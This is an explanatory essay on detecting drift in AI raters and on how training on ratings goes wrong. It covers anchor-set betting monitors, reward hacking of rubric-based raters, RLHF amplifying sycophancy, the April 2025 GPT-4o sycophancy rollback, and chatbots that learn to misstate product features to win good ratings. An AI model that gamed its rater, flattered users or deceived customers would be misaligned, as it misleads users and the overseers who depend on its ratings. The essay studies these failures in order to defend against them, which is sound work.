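The product monitor uses two AI raters. A cheap one scores every item, and a strong one scores a random sample, which is 30% of the items in Li's main tests. The strong rater's scores are used to correct the cheap rater's, as in prediction-powered inference. For each criterion and topic, the monitor tests whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level. When Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked topics separately detected it in about three-quarters of streams.

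This monitor treats the strong rater as correct, so it can't distinguish a stricter strong rater from a worse product. An update to the cheap rater matters less, because the strong scores correct its errors. The second monitor checks for changes in the strong rater with an anchor set, a fixed set of old outputs with frozen human labels that the current rater rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these outputs, so if their scores move, the rater must have changed.

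At regular positions in the stream, such as every fifth item, the strong rater scores one randomly chosen anchor. Let y be that score and h the anchor's human label, both between 0 and 1. The gap between them, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

A g of 0.5 means that the rater matches the label, and a lower g means that it is stricter. Let q be the average of g over the whole anchor set when monitoring starts. The monitor then works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each anchor that the rater has changed. The bet multiplies the wealth by

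e = 1 + λ · s · (q − g).

Here s is +1 for a bet that the rater has become stricter and −1 for a bet that it has become more lenient, and the monitor runs both. The size of the bet, λ, is zero or more, and depends only on earlier anchors. It also has an upper limit so that wealth can never become negative. After n anchors, the wealth is

M = e₁ · e₂ · … · eₙ.

If the rater hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so e is 1 on average and the gambler is playing a fair game. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If the rater has changed, one of the two bets tends to win and the gambler's wealth grows exponentially. Statisticians call the factors e "e-values".

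The alarm goes off when the wealth of any bet reaches

2R / α,

where R is the number of criteria, the 2 is for the two directions, and α is the chance of a false alarm the developer will accept. With one criterion and a 5% error budget, the threshold is 2 × 1 / 0.05 = 40. Each of the two bets has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever getting there by luck, which adds up to 5%. This holds even if the developer looks after every anchor.

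Detecting a change in the AI rater doesn't require the human labels. They are the same at the start and at the end, so they cancel out of the change in the average gap between the rater's scores and the labels. Comparing the rater's scores with its own earlier scores on the same anchors would reveal the change too. The labels are needed to decide whether the new rater is better or worse than the old one, which the alarm can't show.

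### Two alarms and a guard window

When a rater becomes stricter, the change affects both monitors, and either alarm can go off first. Li's rule for interpreting the alarms uses a guard window, w, the number of items to wait after a product alarm before believing it. P is the position of the product alarm, and A is the position of the anchor alarm.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | No change |
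| Only the anchor alarm goes off, or A ≤ P + w | The rater changed |
| Only the product alarm goes off, or A > P + w | The product changed |

Suppose an update makes the rater score the anchors 0.2 lower, so that g falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ = 0.5, each anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. Real scores are noisy, so 1.05 is the typical growth per anchor. At that rate, the wealth reaches 40 after about 76 anchors (ln 40 / ln 1.05 ≈ 75.6). If the rater scores one anchor for every ten items, the anchor alarm goes off about 760 items after the update.

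Meanwhile, the stricter scores set off the product alarm at item 500. With a guard window of 300 items, the developer waits until item 800, sees the anchor alarm at item 760 and correctly concludes that the rater changed. With a window of 200 items, the wait ends at item 700 and the developer wrongly concludes that the product got worse.

Scoring an anchor at every fifth item would move the anchor alarm to item 380, before the product alarm, so no window would be needed. Subtler changes take much longer to detect. If each anchor multiplies wealth by only 1.02, the alarm needs 187 anchors, or 1,870 items at one anchor in ten. A wider window delays the response to a real decline, but the chance of wrongly blaming the rater stays at or below α because the anchor alarm has the same error limit however long the developer waits.

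### Tests on two rater changes

Li tested the system on 1,498 chatbot replies with human scores on five criteria, and then on 1,498 summaries with human scores on four. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strong rater. In one test, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more leniently on nearly every criterion. In the other, Li kept the model but prompted it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Each stream had 1,200 items, with the change after item 300. These results use 200 anchors, one for every five items, and α = 0.1. The guard window was 300 items for the strict prompt.

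| Test | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed, false alarm | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| More lenient model, detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt, attributed to the rater | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product got worse, attributed to the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

Li gives the third result for summaries as 240 of 240, but the detailed results contain only 120 such streams, all of them correct.

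The 60 of 60 is also slightly generous. In a comparison with other methods, Li gives 97% for the same test, probably because two of the alarms came before the rater had changed. The result also depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one for every 20 items, the system caught the lenient model in only 4 of 60 streams. The system did not attribute the lenient model's scores to the product in any stream, but this was easy because the product monitor checks only for falling scores and a lenient rater raises them.

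The strict prompt is therefore the real test of attribution. In 60 of the 120 streams, the product got worse at the same time as the rater changed, and "the rater changed" counts as the correct verdict for those. In the 60 where only the rater changed, the verdict was right in 57. With a guard window of 50 items, it was right in only 91 of all 120.

The strongest conventional alternative Li tried was a Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes in an average. With its threshold set on 60 streams without a change, it kept false alarms to 8% but caught the lenient model in only 8% of streams of chatbot replies. The betting method had few false alarms and detected the lenient model, but slowly, with a median delay of 498 items.

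Monitoring this way costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong rater score everything. The cheap rater accounts for 0.125, the strong rater's sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20, and the rest comes from variation between streams. A cheaper configuration costs 0.21 times as much, but it missed the product's decline in about 95% of streams. At Li's prices, strong ratings cost $1.56 per 1,000 items, so the 0.64 version saves about 56 cents per 1,000. That is worthwhile for a product with millions of conversations a day, but a small developer could have the strong rater score everything and add the anchors. These costs don't include paying people to label the anchors.

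*Who Drifted* is a preprint by a single author, and nobody seems to have tested the method independently yet. Li replayed stored scores instead of calling a live rater, so an unchanged rater in the simulation gave an anchor exactly the same score every time. A live rater's scores can change between runs even when the model is pinned. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet changed about 5% and 4% of their verdicts on one benchmark between runs. A starting average q from a single run would therefore be slightly wrong, and a monitor that runs for long enough will report the error as drift. Averaging several runs at the start would reduce the error.

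The change in Li's tests also always came early, after about 60 anchors. Li sets the size of each bet from the average of past anchors. If that average covers the entire history, a long quiet period would make the bets tiny and the alarm slow. A developer could restart the wealth at 1 every month. With a false-alarm budget of 5% per month, this would produce at most one false alarm every 20 months on average.

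There is better evidence for anchors in general than for this method. Sunkavalli compared old and new raters on the same anchor essays with an ordinary paired test. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. This approach works well when the developer knows when the rater was updated.

### Rescoring old outputs when an alarm goes off

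Sunkavalli's result suggests a shortcut that Li doesn't test. After a product alarm, a developer can have the rater rescore all 200 anchors immediately, for about 31 cents at Li's prices, and compare the scores with the earlier ones instead of waiting for the anchor monitor. Regularly scoring a few anchors is still useful, because a rater that becomes more lenient may never set off a product alarm.

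The shortcut also helps when the rater and the product change at the same time, which is the main weakness of Li's rule. The verdict is then "the rater changed", and a real decline can go unnoticed until the developer has fixed the rater. Li chose this deliberately, because a product alarm from a changed rater is unreliable. But a developer who has kept last month's replies can split the drop as with human raters, by having the current rater rescore a sample of them. For the chatbot whose average fell from 0.80 to 0.74, if the old replies now score 0.75, the rater accounts for 0.05 of the drop and the chatbot for 0.01. At Li's prices, rescoring 500 replies costs less than a dollar. If the old version of the rater is still available, the developer should also score both sets of replies with it.

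### Changes that an average doesn't show

Li's anchor monitor tracks the average gap between the AI rater's scores and the human labels, but a rater can change completely without changing that average. Suppose half of the anchors have a human label of 0.6 and half have 1.0, and the old rater matched them all. If the new rater gives everything 0.8, its scores no longer distinguish good replies from bad ones, but the average gap is still zero, so the change does not trigger the alarm. Adding a bet on the absolute gap would catch this, because the absolute gap has risen from 0 to 0.2.

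Something close to this happened in Zhang and Yang's study when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so only the step of turning its judgement into a number had failed. The average score moved, so an anchor alarm would probably have gone off. But if a developer had responded by subtracting the shift, the rater would still have given almost every proposal the same score.

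Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on anchors before a new version goes into use, to answer three questions in order.

| Question | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still separate good from bad? | Over half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items score nearly alike | Don't use the new version |
| Does the new version rank items differently? | The old and new rankings differ more than two runs of the same version | Rescore the items, or keep the old version |
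| Has only the average moved? | More than a tenth of the items cross the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

They chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data, and then tested the diagnosis on only two more pairs of models. The order of the questions is still sensible, because recalibration works only for the last problem. For example, in their tests, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction fits both. Sunkavalli found something similar with essays. Calibrating the harshest cheap rater on 100 of them cut the share that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but 26% were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, including those that now wrongly passed.

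### How an anchor set goes bad

Anchors represent only the traffic the developer drew them from. If people start using the chatbot for code and the anchors are all about travel, a rater that becomes stricter only about code will not set off the alarm. Li's anchor monitor pools all topics, so even with a balanced anchor set it is weak at detecting a change confined to one topic. Raters can fail on one kind of task and not another. The Mistral rater that collapsed on research proposals, for example, could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

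Anchors can also exaggerate or understate a shift. Zhang and Yang's anchors included proposals chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On these, Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 on other proposals, which could be chance. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 on the anchors and by 0.73 on the others. An anchor set is therefore good for detecting a shift but poor for estimating how far scores have moved on live traffic. A random sample of recent outputs gives a better estimate.

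The developer should regularly add new anchors from recent traffic. But each new anchor gets its starting score from the current rater, so that score already includes any drift so far. Keeping some of the original anchors permanently lets the developer detect slow drift that builds up over many replacements.

If the anchors and their human labels leak into a new model's training data, the model may reproduce those labels while scoring everything else differently. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen model could identify 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one. The two versions also differed more on the proposals that the model recognized, but those proposals were also older and had higher scores, which might explain the difference. Li's anchors came from public datasets, which is fine for an experiment, but a developer should write or collect private ones and should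 not use them to adjust the rater's prompt.

Finally, the labels can become outdated. People's criteria change as they see more outputs, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this with 1.26 million human comparisons between models whose versions never changed. Outdated labels don't set off an anchor alarm while the rater stays the same, but they mislead the developer when someone updates the rater to follow the current criteria. The alarm then goes off correctly, because the rater has changed, but the new rater appears to have moved away from human judgement when it has moved towards it. The solution is to have people relabel a sample of the anchors, without seeing the old labels, before deciding which version of the rater is better.

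### AI raters that check one another

Using a second AI rater to check the first saves money on human labels, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that evaluating models with models adds uncertainty unless human judgement or real task results anchor it. Each AI rater can agree closely with the one before it while the ratings move away from what people think.

Suppose a developer accepts an AI rater because it agrees with people's yes-or-no labels on 95% of items. The developer later replaces it with a newer rater that agrees with it on 95% of items, and chooses each later replacement the same way. If a random 5% of labels change each time, the fifth rater agrees with the original human labels on (1 + 0.9⁵) / 2, or about 80% of items. The fifth rater might be better than this, since a newer model may correct its predecessor's mistakes, but the developer can't tell from how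 often each rater agrees with the one before it.

Using several AI raters at once helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI raters judge about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The number of independent votes that k raters are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

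where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such raters would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI raters were worth about 3.5 independent ones because they shared errors, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove those errors. Yang and colleagues found that asking the same rater again adds almost nothing. Their smallest model was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% accurate with five.

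AI raters can also agree with one another more than people do and still be poor substitutes for them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three AI raters score legal reasoning about human rights cases. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement corrected for chance was 0.41 among the AI raters and 0.09 among the people. But the AI raters' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Part of the reason must be that the average of three people who barely agree is a noisy standard. The AI raters weren't necessarily wrong, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

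If the AI rater and its checker come from the same provider, a model update can make both drift in the same direction, so they keep agreeing even though both have changed. A checker from another company, or an open model with frozen weights, at least won't change with the same update.

A developer can avoid a chain of comparisons between AI raters by comparing each new rater with human labels, including some recent ones, instead of with the rater it replaces. A second AI rater is still useful for choosing which items people should check. When two raters that usually agree give different scores, at least one is wrong, so a person learns more from judging that item than from judging one on which the raters agree. As with routing, people should also check a random sample of the items on which the raters agree.

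## Using ratings to train models and decide releases

A stable AI rater's scores can still become misleading once a developer trains on them, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the rater approves by mistake. People who rate the new replies may then adjust their standards to what they keep seeing, as some EvalGen participants did, and the next round of training uses their ratings. After a few rounds, the model can be far from what anyone wanted, even if every rater behaved normally.

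Users take part in this loop too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that what a user asks next partly reflects the assistant's earlier replies, so repeatedly choosing something is weak evidence of a fixed preference. Its example is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. The paper proposes this as a mechanism to investigate, by analogy with social media, and has no new data on chatbots.

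Ratings can also become skewed when some users stop giving them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped conversing with it and kept it only for practical tasks. If such people stop rating conversations, a growing share of the ratings comes from users who like being flattered.

### How a small bias grows in training

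*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an AI rater's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias part of a score comes from whatever the rater likes for bad reasons, such as length, flattery or claims in the reply that it is correct. During training, the model can raise its score by improving quality or by exploiting the bias, and it tends to do whichever is easier. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the bias part grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

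Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how fast this can happen. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human ratings.) Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the standard setup, training raises the model's average reward but penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. The best solution gives each reply y a probability proportional to

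(original probability of y) × e^(β·r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward learned from the ratings, and β is the optimization pressure, or how strongly training favors high rewards.

Suppose raters compare two replies to a user with a false belief, and 60% of the time they prefer the reply that agrees with the user over the one that corrects them. The usual reward model turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing replies get the same reward and all correcting replies get the same lower one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β is how strongly training favors higher reward.

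| Pressure β | Model that first agreed 20% of the time | Model that first agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

So raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can produce a model that almost always agrees. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the original model is confident in what it knows. The last column supports this for light training, but under strong training pressure, even a model that starts out correcting people 99% of the time loses that habit.

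Picking the highest-scoring of several replies has a similar effect, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the reward model always scores agreement even slightly above correction, the highest-scoring of ten replies will agree whenever at least one of the ten does. For the model that agrees 20% of the time, the probability of this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The average reward can also hide the problem. A few replies that agree with the user and get very high rewards barely affect the average, but they dominate when training optimizes strongly for reward. A developer who tests a reward model with a little training may therefore see sycophancy fall and then rise in the full run.

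All this assumes that raters favor agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that preference datasets reward social flattery, and that 11 models protected users' self-image more often than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. Those figures don't show that the ratings made the models flattering, but Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every configuration. The preference model in Anthropic's disempowerment study had no such bias, and selecting by its scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies, as the theory predicts.

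They propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example, the penalty would lower the reward for agreeing replies by 0.41. To penalize only agreement with false beliefs, the developer needs to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and the raters were bad at judging that. Otherwise, the penalty must also apply to agreement with true beliefs. The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy below its original 20%.

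### Models that learn an AI rater's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this with AI raters in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI rater checked each answer against a rubric written for that question. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the rater marked as met.

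Some training runs used a weak rater, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies rated the same answers but had no influence on training. The weak rater agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong rater agreed on 92% of each.

With the weak rater, the training score climbed sharply while the panel's score soon leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the model had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members.

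| Rater used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise could occur without exploitation, because as a model runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, more of its new credits will come from rater errors. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also suggest exploitation. The model trained with the weak rater peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong rater was still improving at the end.

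The raters mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of mistakes), when they read a missing required point into the answer (35%), or when the answer made a related but different claim (29%). The weak rater made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A developer could therefore prevent many of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria into single ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) goes further and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

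A stronger rater doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the rater, AI judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so a longer answer could earn points for what it added and lose little for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues support this explanation only with correlations. Still, AI raters tend to favor long answers, so their preference for the original is more believable.

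A developer can look for early signs during training that the model is exploiting its rater. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had both the training rater and a stronger rater from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. The researchers watched for the gap between the two scores to widen and ignored its size, since a fixed bias in either rater would also create a gap. The method can't reveal a mistake that both raters share. According to *RubricArmor*, the paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

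Mahmoud and colleagues propose a sign that needs no second rater. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, the measure correlated at 0.91 or more with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Four runs is a small sample, but the weak rater's training scores gave no warning.

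### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The loop has also gone wrong in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

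Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose replies that agree with the user score 0.2 lower than replies that correct the user, and each of two changes raises the score of agreeing replies by 0.15. With either change alone, agreeing replies still score 0.05 lower, so training discourages them. With both, they score 0.1 higher, so training encourages them. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

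The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.
- Safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned users with malicious aims.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
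- Expert testers chatted with the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers. It went with the numbers and launched the model. Two days later, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the launch was the wrong decision.

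The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the model had just trained on. Good results showed that the training had worked, but the problem came from what the training had taught the model.

OpenAI wrote this account within a week of the rollback and described it as an early assessment. The company said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it reported no experiment separating the thumbs signal from the other changes, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Later research, including the calculation by Shapira and colleagues, supports the mechanism. In the disempowerment study, Claude's users also gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, so the signal still had this flaw at another company in late 2025. Anderson and colleagues argue that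 labels rewarding affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement of the user's beliefs. They see OpenAI's rollback as a sign that the problem isn't a rare edge case, though a single rollback is little evidence of how common it is.

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer might therefore have someone read the conversations that get a thumbs-down, and give little weight to thumbs-up as a reward. However, some people will click thumbs-down on a correct answer that contradicts them.

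### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

A chatbot in an online shop can get a good rating by falsely claiming that a cheap television has 8K resolution, because the customer rates the chat before finding out at home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive with hindsight simulation, in which the rater learns a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Their procedure has five steps.

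1. The chatbot gets a table of three products with their prices and eight features each. The customer, played by the model Llama-3.1-70B, can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K.
2. The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides in each which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts consequences, reveals what happened. For example, the television turns out not to have 8K.
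4. Knowing this, the customer says which shop gave better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback skips step 3. The researchers compared the two by the customer's satisfaction and by the real benefit of the purchase, both on scales from −1 to 1. The benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model, trained with PPO, a common method that uses a reward model:

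| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback left customers almost perfectly satisfied, though most of them bought the wrong thing. Training on hindsight feedback moved the result in the right direction, but a score of 0.18 is modest, since a customer who always leaves without buying scores 0.

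The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people from Prolific. Each person had one shopping task and chose from prepared questions.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
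| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart at the point when developers usually ask for ratings. This is the study's best evidence because the customers were real, but training had relied on an AI playing the customer. To check the AI's judgments, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the AI in all ten. With only ten scenarios, this result is still compatible with a true match rate of about 70%.

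The simulated outcome is the obvious weak point. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate as long as the chatbot can't influence it, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. The third row of the first table supports them, since a much weaker simulator reduced the benefit by only 0.06. But predicting whether a television has 8K is easy with a table that lists the answer, and no such table exists for a user wondering whether to confront a friend.

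Independence also doesn't stop every kind of exploitation, because the chatbot still influences what the customer does, and the simulated outcome depends on that. If the world model is too optimistic about confrontations, for example, the chatbot will learn to recommend them, exploiting the world model's mistakes instead of the customer's. This study didn't test a task where the world model had a systematic bias of that kind.

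Training with hindsight also depends on what the simulation reveals. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no reason to complain. Customers learned nothing about products they hadn't bought, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for hiding a cheaper option. Revealing the features of all the products would solve this in a simulated shop, but it is rarely possible in real life.

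A simulation must also stop at some point. The paper's theory gives later benefits less weight, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step into the future. If a simulation covers N steps after the decision, a share γ^(N+1) of the total possible value lies beyond it. With γ = 0.9 per week, stopping after four weeks ignores up to 59% of that value, and stopping after 20 weeks ignores up to 11%. To capture slow harms such as dependence, the simulator would have to predict a person's life months ahead.

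### Asking real users again

Instead of simulating an outcome, researchers can collect a delayed rating, which a person gives after seeing the consequences of acting on a reply. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to collect such ratings. When someone discusses shopping, travel, homework or one of six other topics with a chatbot, the extension prompts them for a rating. It then checks their incoming email and prompts them again if a message matches the conversation's topic and shares enough of its words, as a booking confirmation might after a chat about a trip.

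Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of these a second time, on average 44 hours after the first. They changed their trust rating in 40 of the 71, lowering it in 32. The average trust rating fell by 0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045).

The direction of the result is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested five qualities, and a p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after correcting for five tests. All 29 changes in the clarity rating were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which is possible only if the test compared a few units, presumably participants, instead of individual ratings. That is the right way to treat repeated ratings by the same person, but it means the result depends on eight people, most of them students.

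The limits of the scale could also explain some of the pattern, because a first rating of 5 can only fall and a harmfulness rating of 1 can only rise. All 15 changes in harmfulness were upward. A control group that gave second ratings without any related event would show how much ratings change anyway.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues stress that an email about a trip doesn't prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice either. They also mention hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious. The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. Another raised their scores after checking a chatbot's answer against research papers. Neither could have taken what they later learned into account in a first rating.

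Year-long studies find slower changes but have more trouble identifying causes. In a 2024 experiment, 89 people talked to an assigned chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, and 60 others used AI as usual. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependency. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these people a year later. Those with stronger motives for using AI in 2024, such as escape or company, reported more problematic use in 2025, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it did.

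This is an association. The researchers did not assign people their motives, and they measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the start. The follow-up survey asked about emotional use and problematic use at the same time, and the questionnaire the researchers adapted treats turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a symptom, so the two measures partly overlap. Li and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty of separating cause from effect with a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

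If the association that Suh and colleagues report holds up, a shift towards emotional use would be a better warning sign for developers than hours of use. To learn whether the chatbot causes harm, a developer still has to randomly assign users to different versions of it and follow them for long enough, and five weeks may be too short.

### What immediate and delayed ratings are each good for

Immediate ratings cost almost nothing, arrive in large numbers and concern the reply itself. They also leave the judgement to users, who are entitled to a warm, encouraging tone if they enjoy it. A developer should have good evidence before overruling thousands of satisfied users because of what they might later regret.

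Delayed ratings are expensive and sparse. Participants in the browser study earned $40 to $100 each, or $4.50 to $11 for each conversation that received a second rating. A crowdworker's judgement in the dialogue study mentioned earlier cost 16 cents. People who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who ignore it.

Events also make delayed ratings less reliable, because good advice can turn out badly and bad advice can turn out well. Suppose that good advice leads to a happy outcome 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. A developer comparing a chatbot version that always gives good advice with one that always gives bad advice would need about 90 delayed ratings of each to detect the difference reliably. If the rates were 55% and 50%, the developer would need about 1,560 of each.

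It makes sense to collect immediate ratings on everything and delayed ratings on a small random sample, then use the delayed ratings to correct the immediate ones. The formula for correcting many AI ratings with a few human ones works here, with immediate ratings in place of the AI ratings and delayed ratings in place of the human ones. Developers can also use the size of the correction in each topic to judge where immediate ratings are safe to train on. If people rarely change their minds about code but often do about relationship advice, developers can keep the weight on thumbs ratings for code and remove it for relationship advice. The browser study's sample would not work for this because it was not random, since people got a second question only after an email arrived.

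### Updating the AI rater from human corrections

A developer who trains on an AI rater's scores will want to improve the rater whenever people overrule it. If updates are too rare, the model being trained can exploit the rater's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work suggesting that a rubric written in advance misses failures that appear only as the model changes. But updating the rater continuously means that scores from different weeks are no longer comparable, and the rater may learn to accept whatever the people correcting it have grown used to.

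I would keep the rater fixed between checkpoints and update it in batches. At each checkpoint, the developer compares the training rater with a stronger panel on fresh outputs. If the two have started to diverge, people review and correct a batch of the disputed ratings and a random sample of undisputed ones, so that the rater doesn't learn only from odd cases. At least some of these people should be new to the model's habits. The updated rater then rescores the anchor set and some earlier outputs, which shows how far the scale has moved.

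Training should resume from a version saved before the divergence, because the latest version has already learned to exploit the old rater. In the run with GPT-4o-mini as the medical rater, this would have meant going back from step 450 to about step 200.

### Ratings that stay out of training

Once a model has trained on a rating, the rating is no longer an independent check on that model. Mahmoud and colleagues could detect exploitation only because they never used their panel's scores as a reward. A developer should likewise never train on the panel's scores, the labels of the anchor set, the experts' release tests, or the delayed ratings that show whether immediate ones can be trusted. If it trains on thumbs-up ratings, it needs another measure for the A/B test that decides the release.

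Developers can also overfit to held-out ratings without training on them. Suppose a release test wrongly passes a faulty model 5% of the time. If a team keeps adjusting and retesting without fixing the fault, the model has a 40% chance of passing within ten independent attempts. The same problem arises, less visibly, when a team picks the best of many checkpoints by the panel's score. It therefore helps to keep two held-out sets, one for choosing between versions and another that the developer uses only once, on the final candidate.

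Holding ratings back leaves a developer with less of its most valuable training data, expert judgements, and a small team may not be able to spare many. But a few hundred ratings are more useful kept out of training than added to it, where they would make little difference among thousands of others.

### Expert doubts and favorable averages

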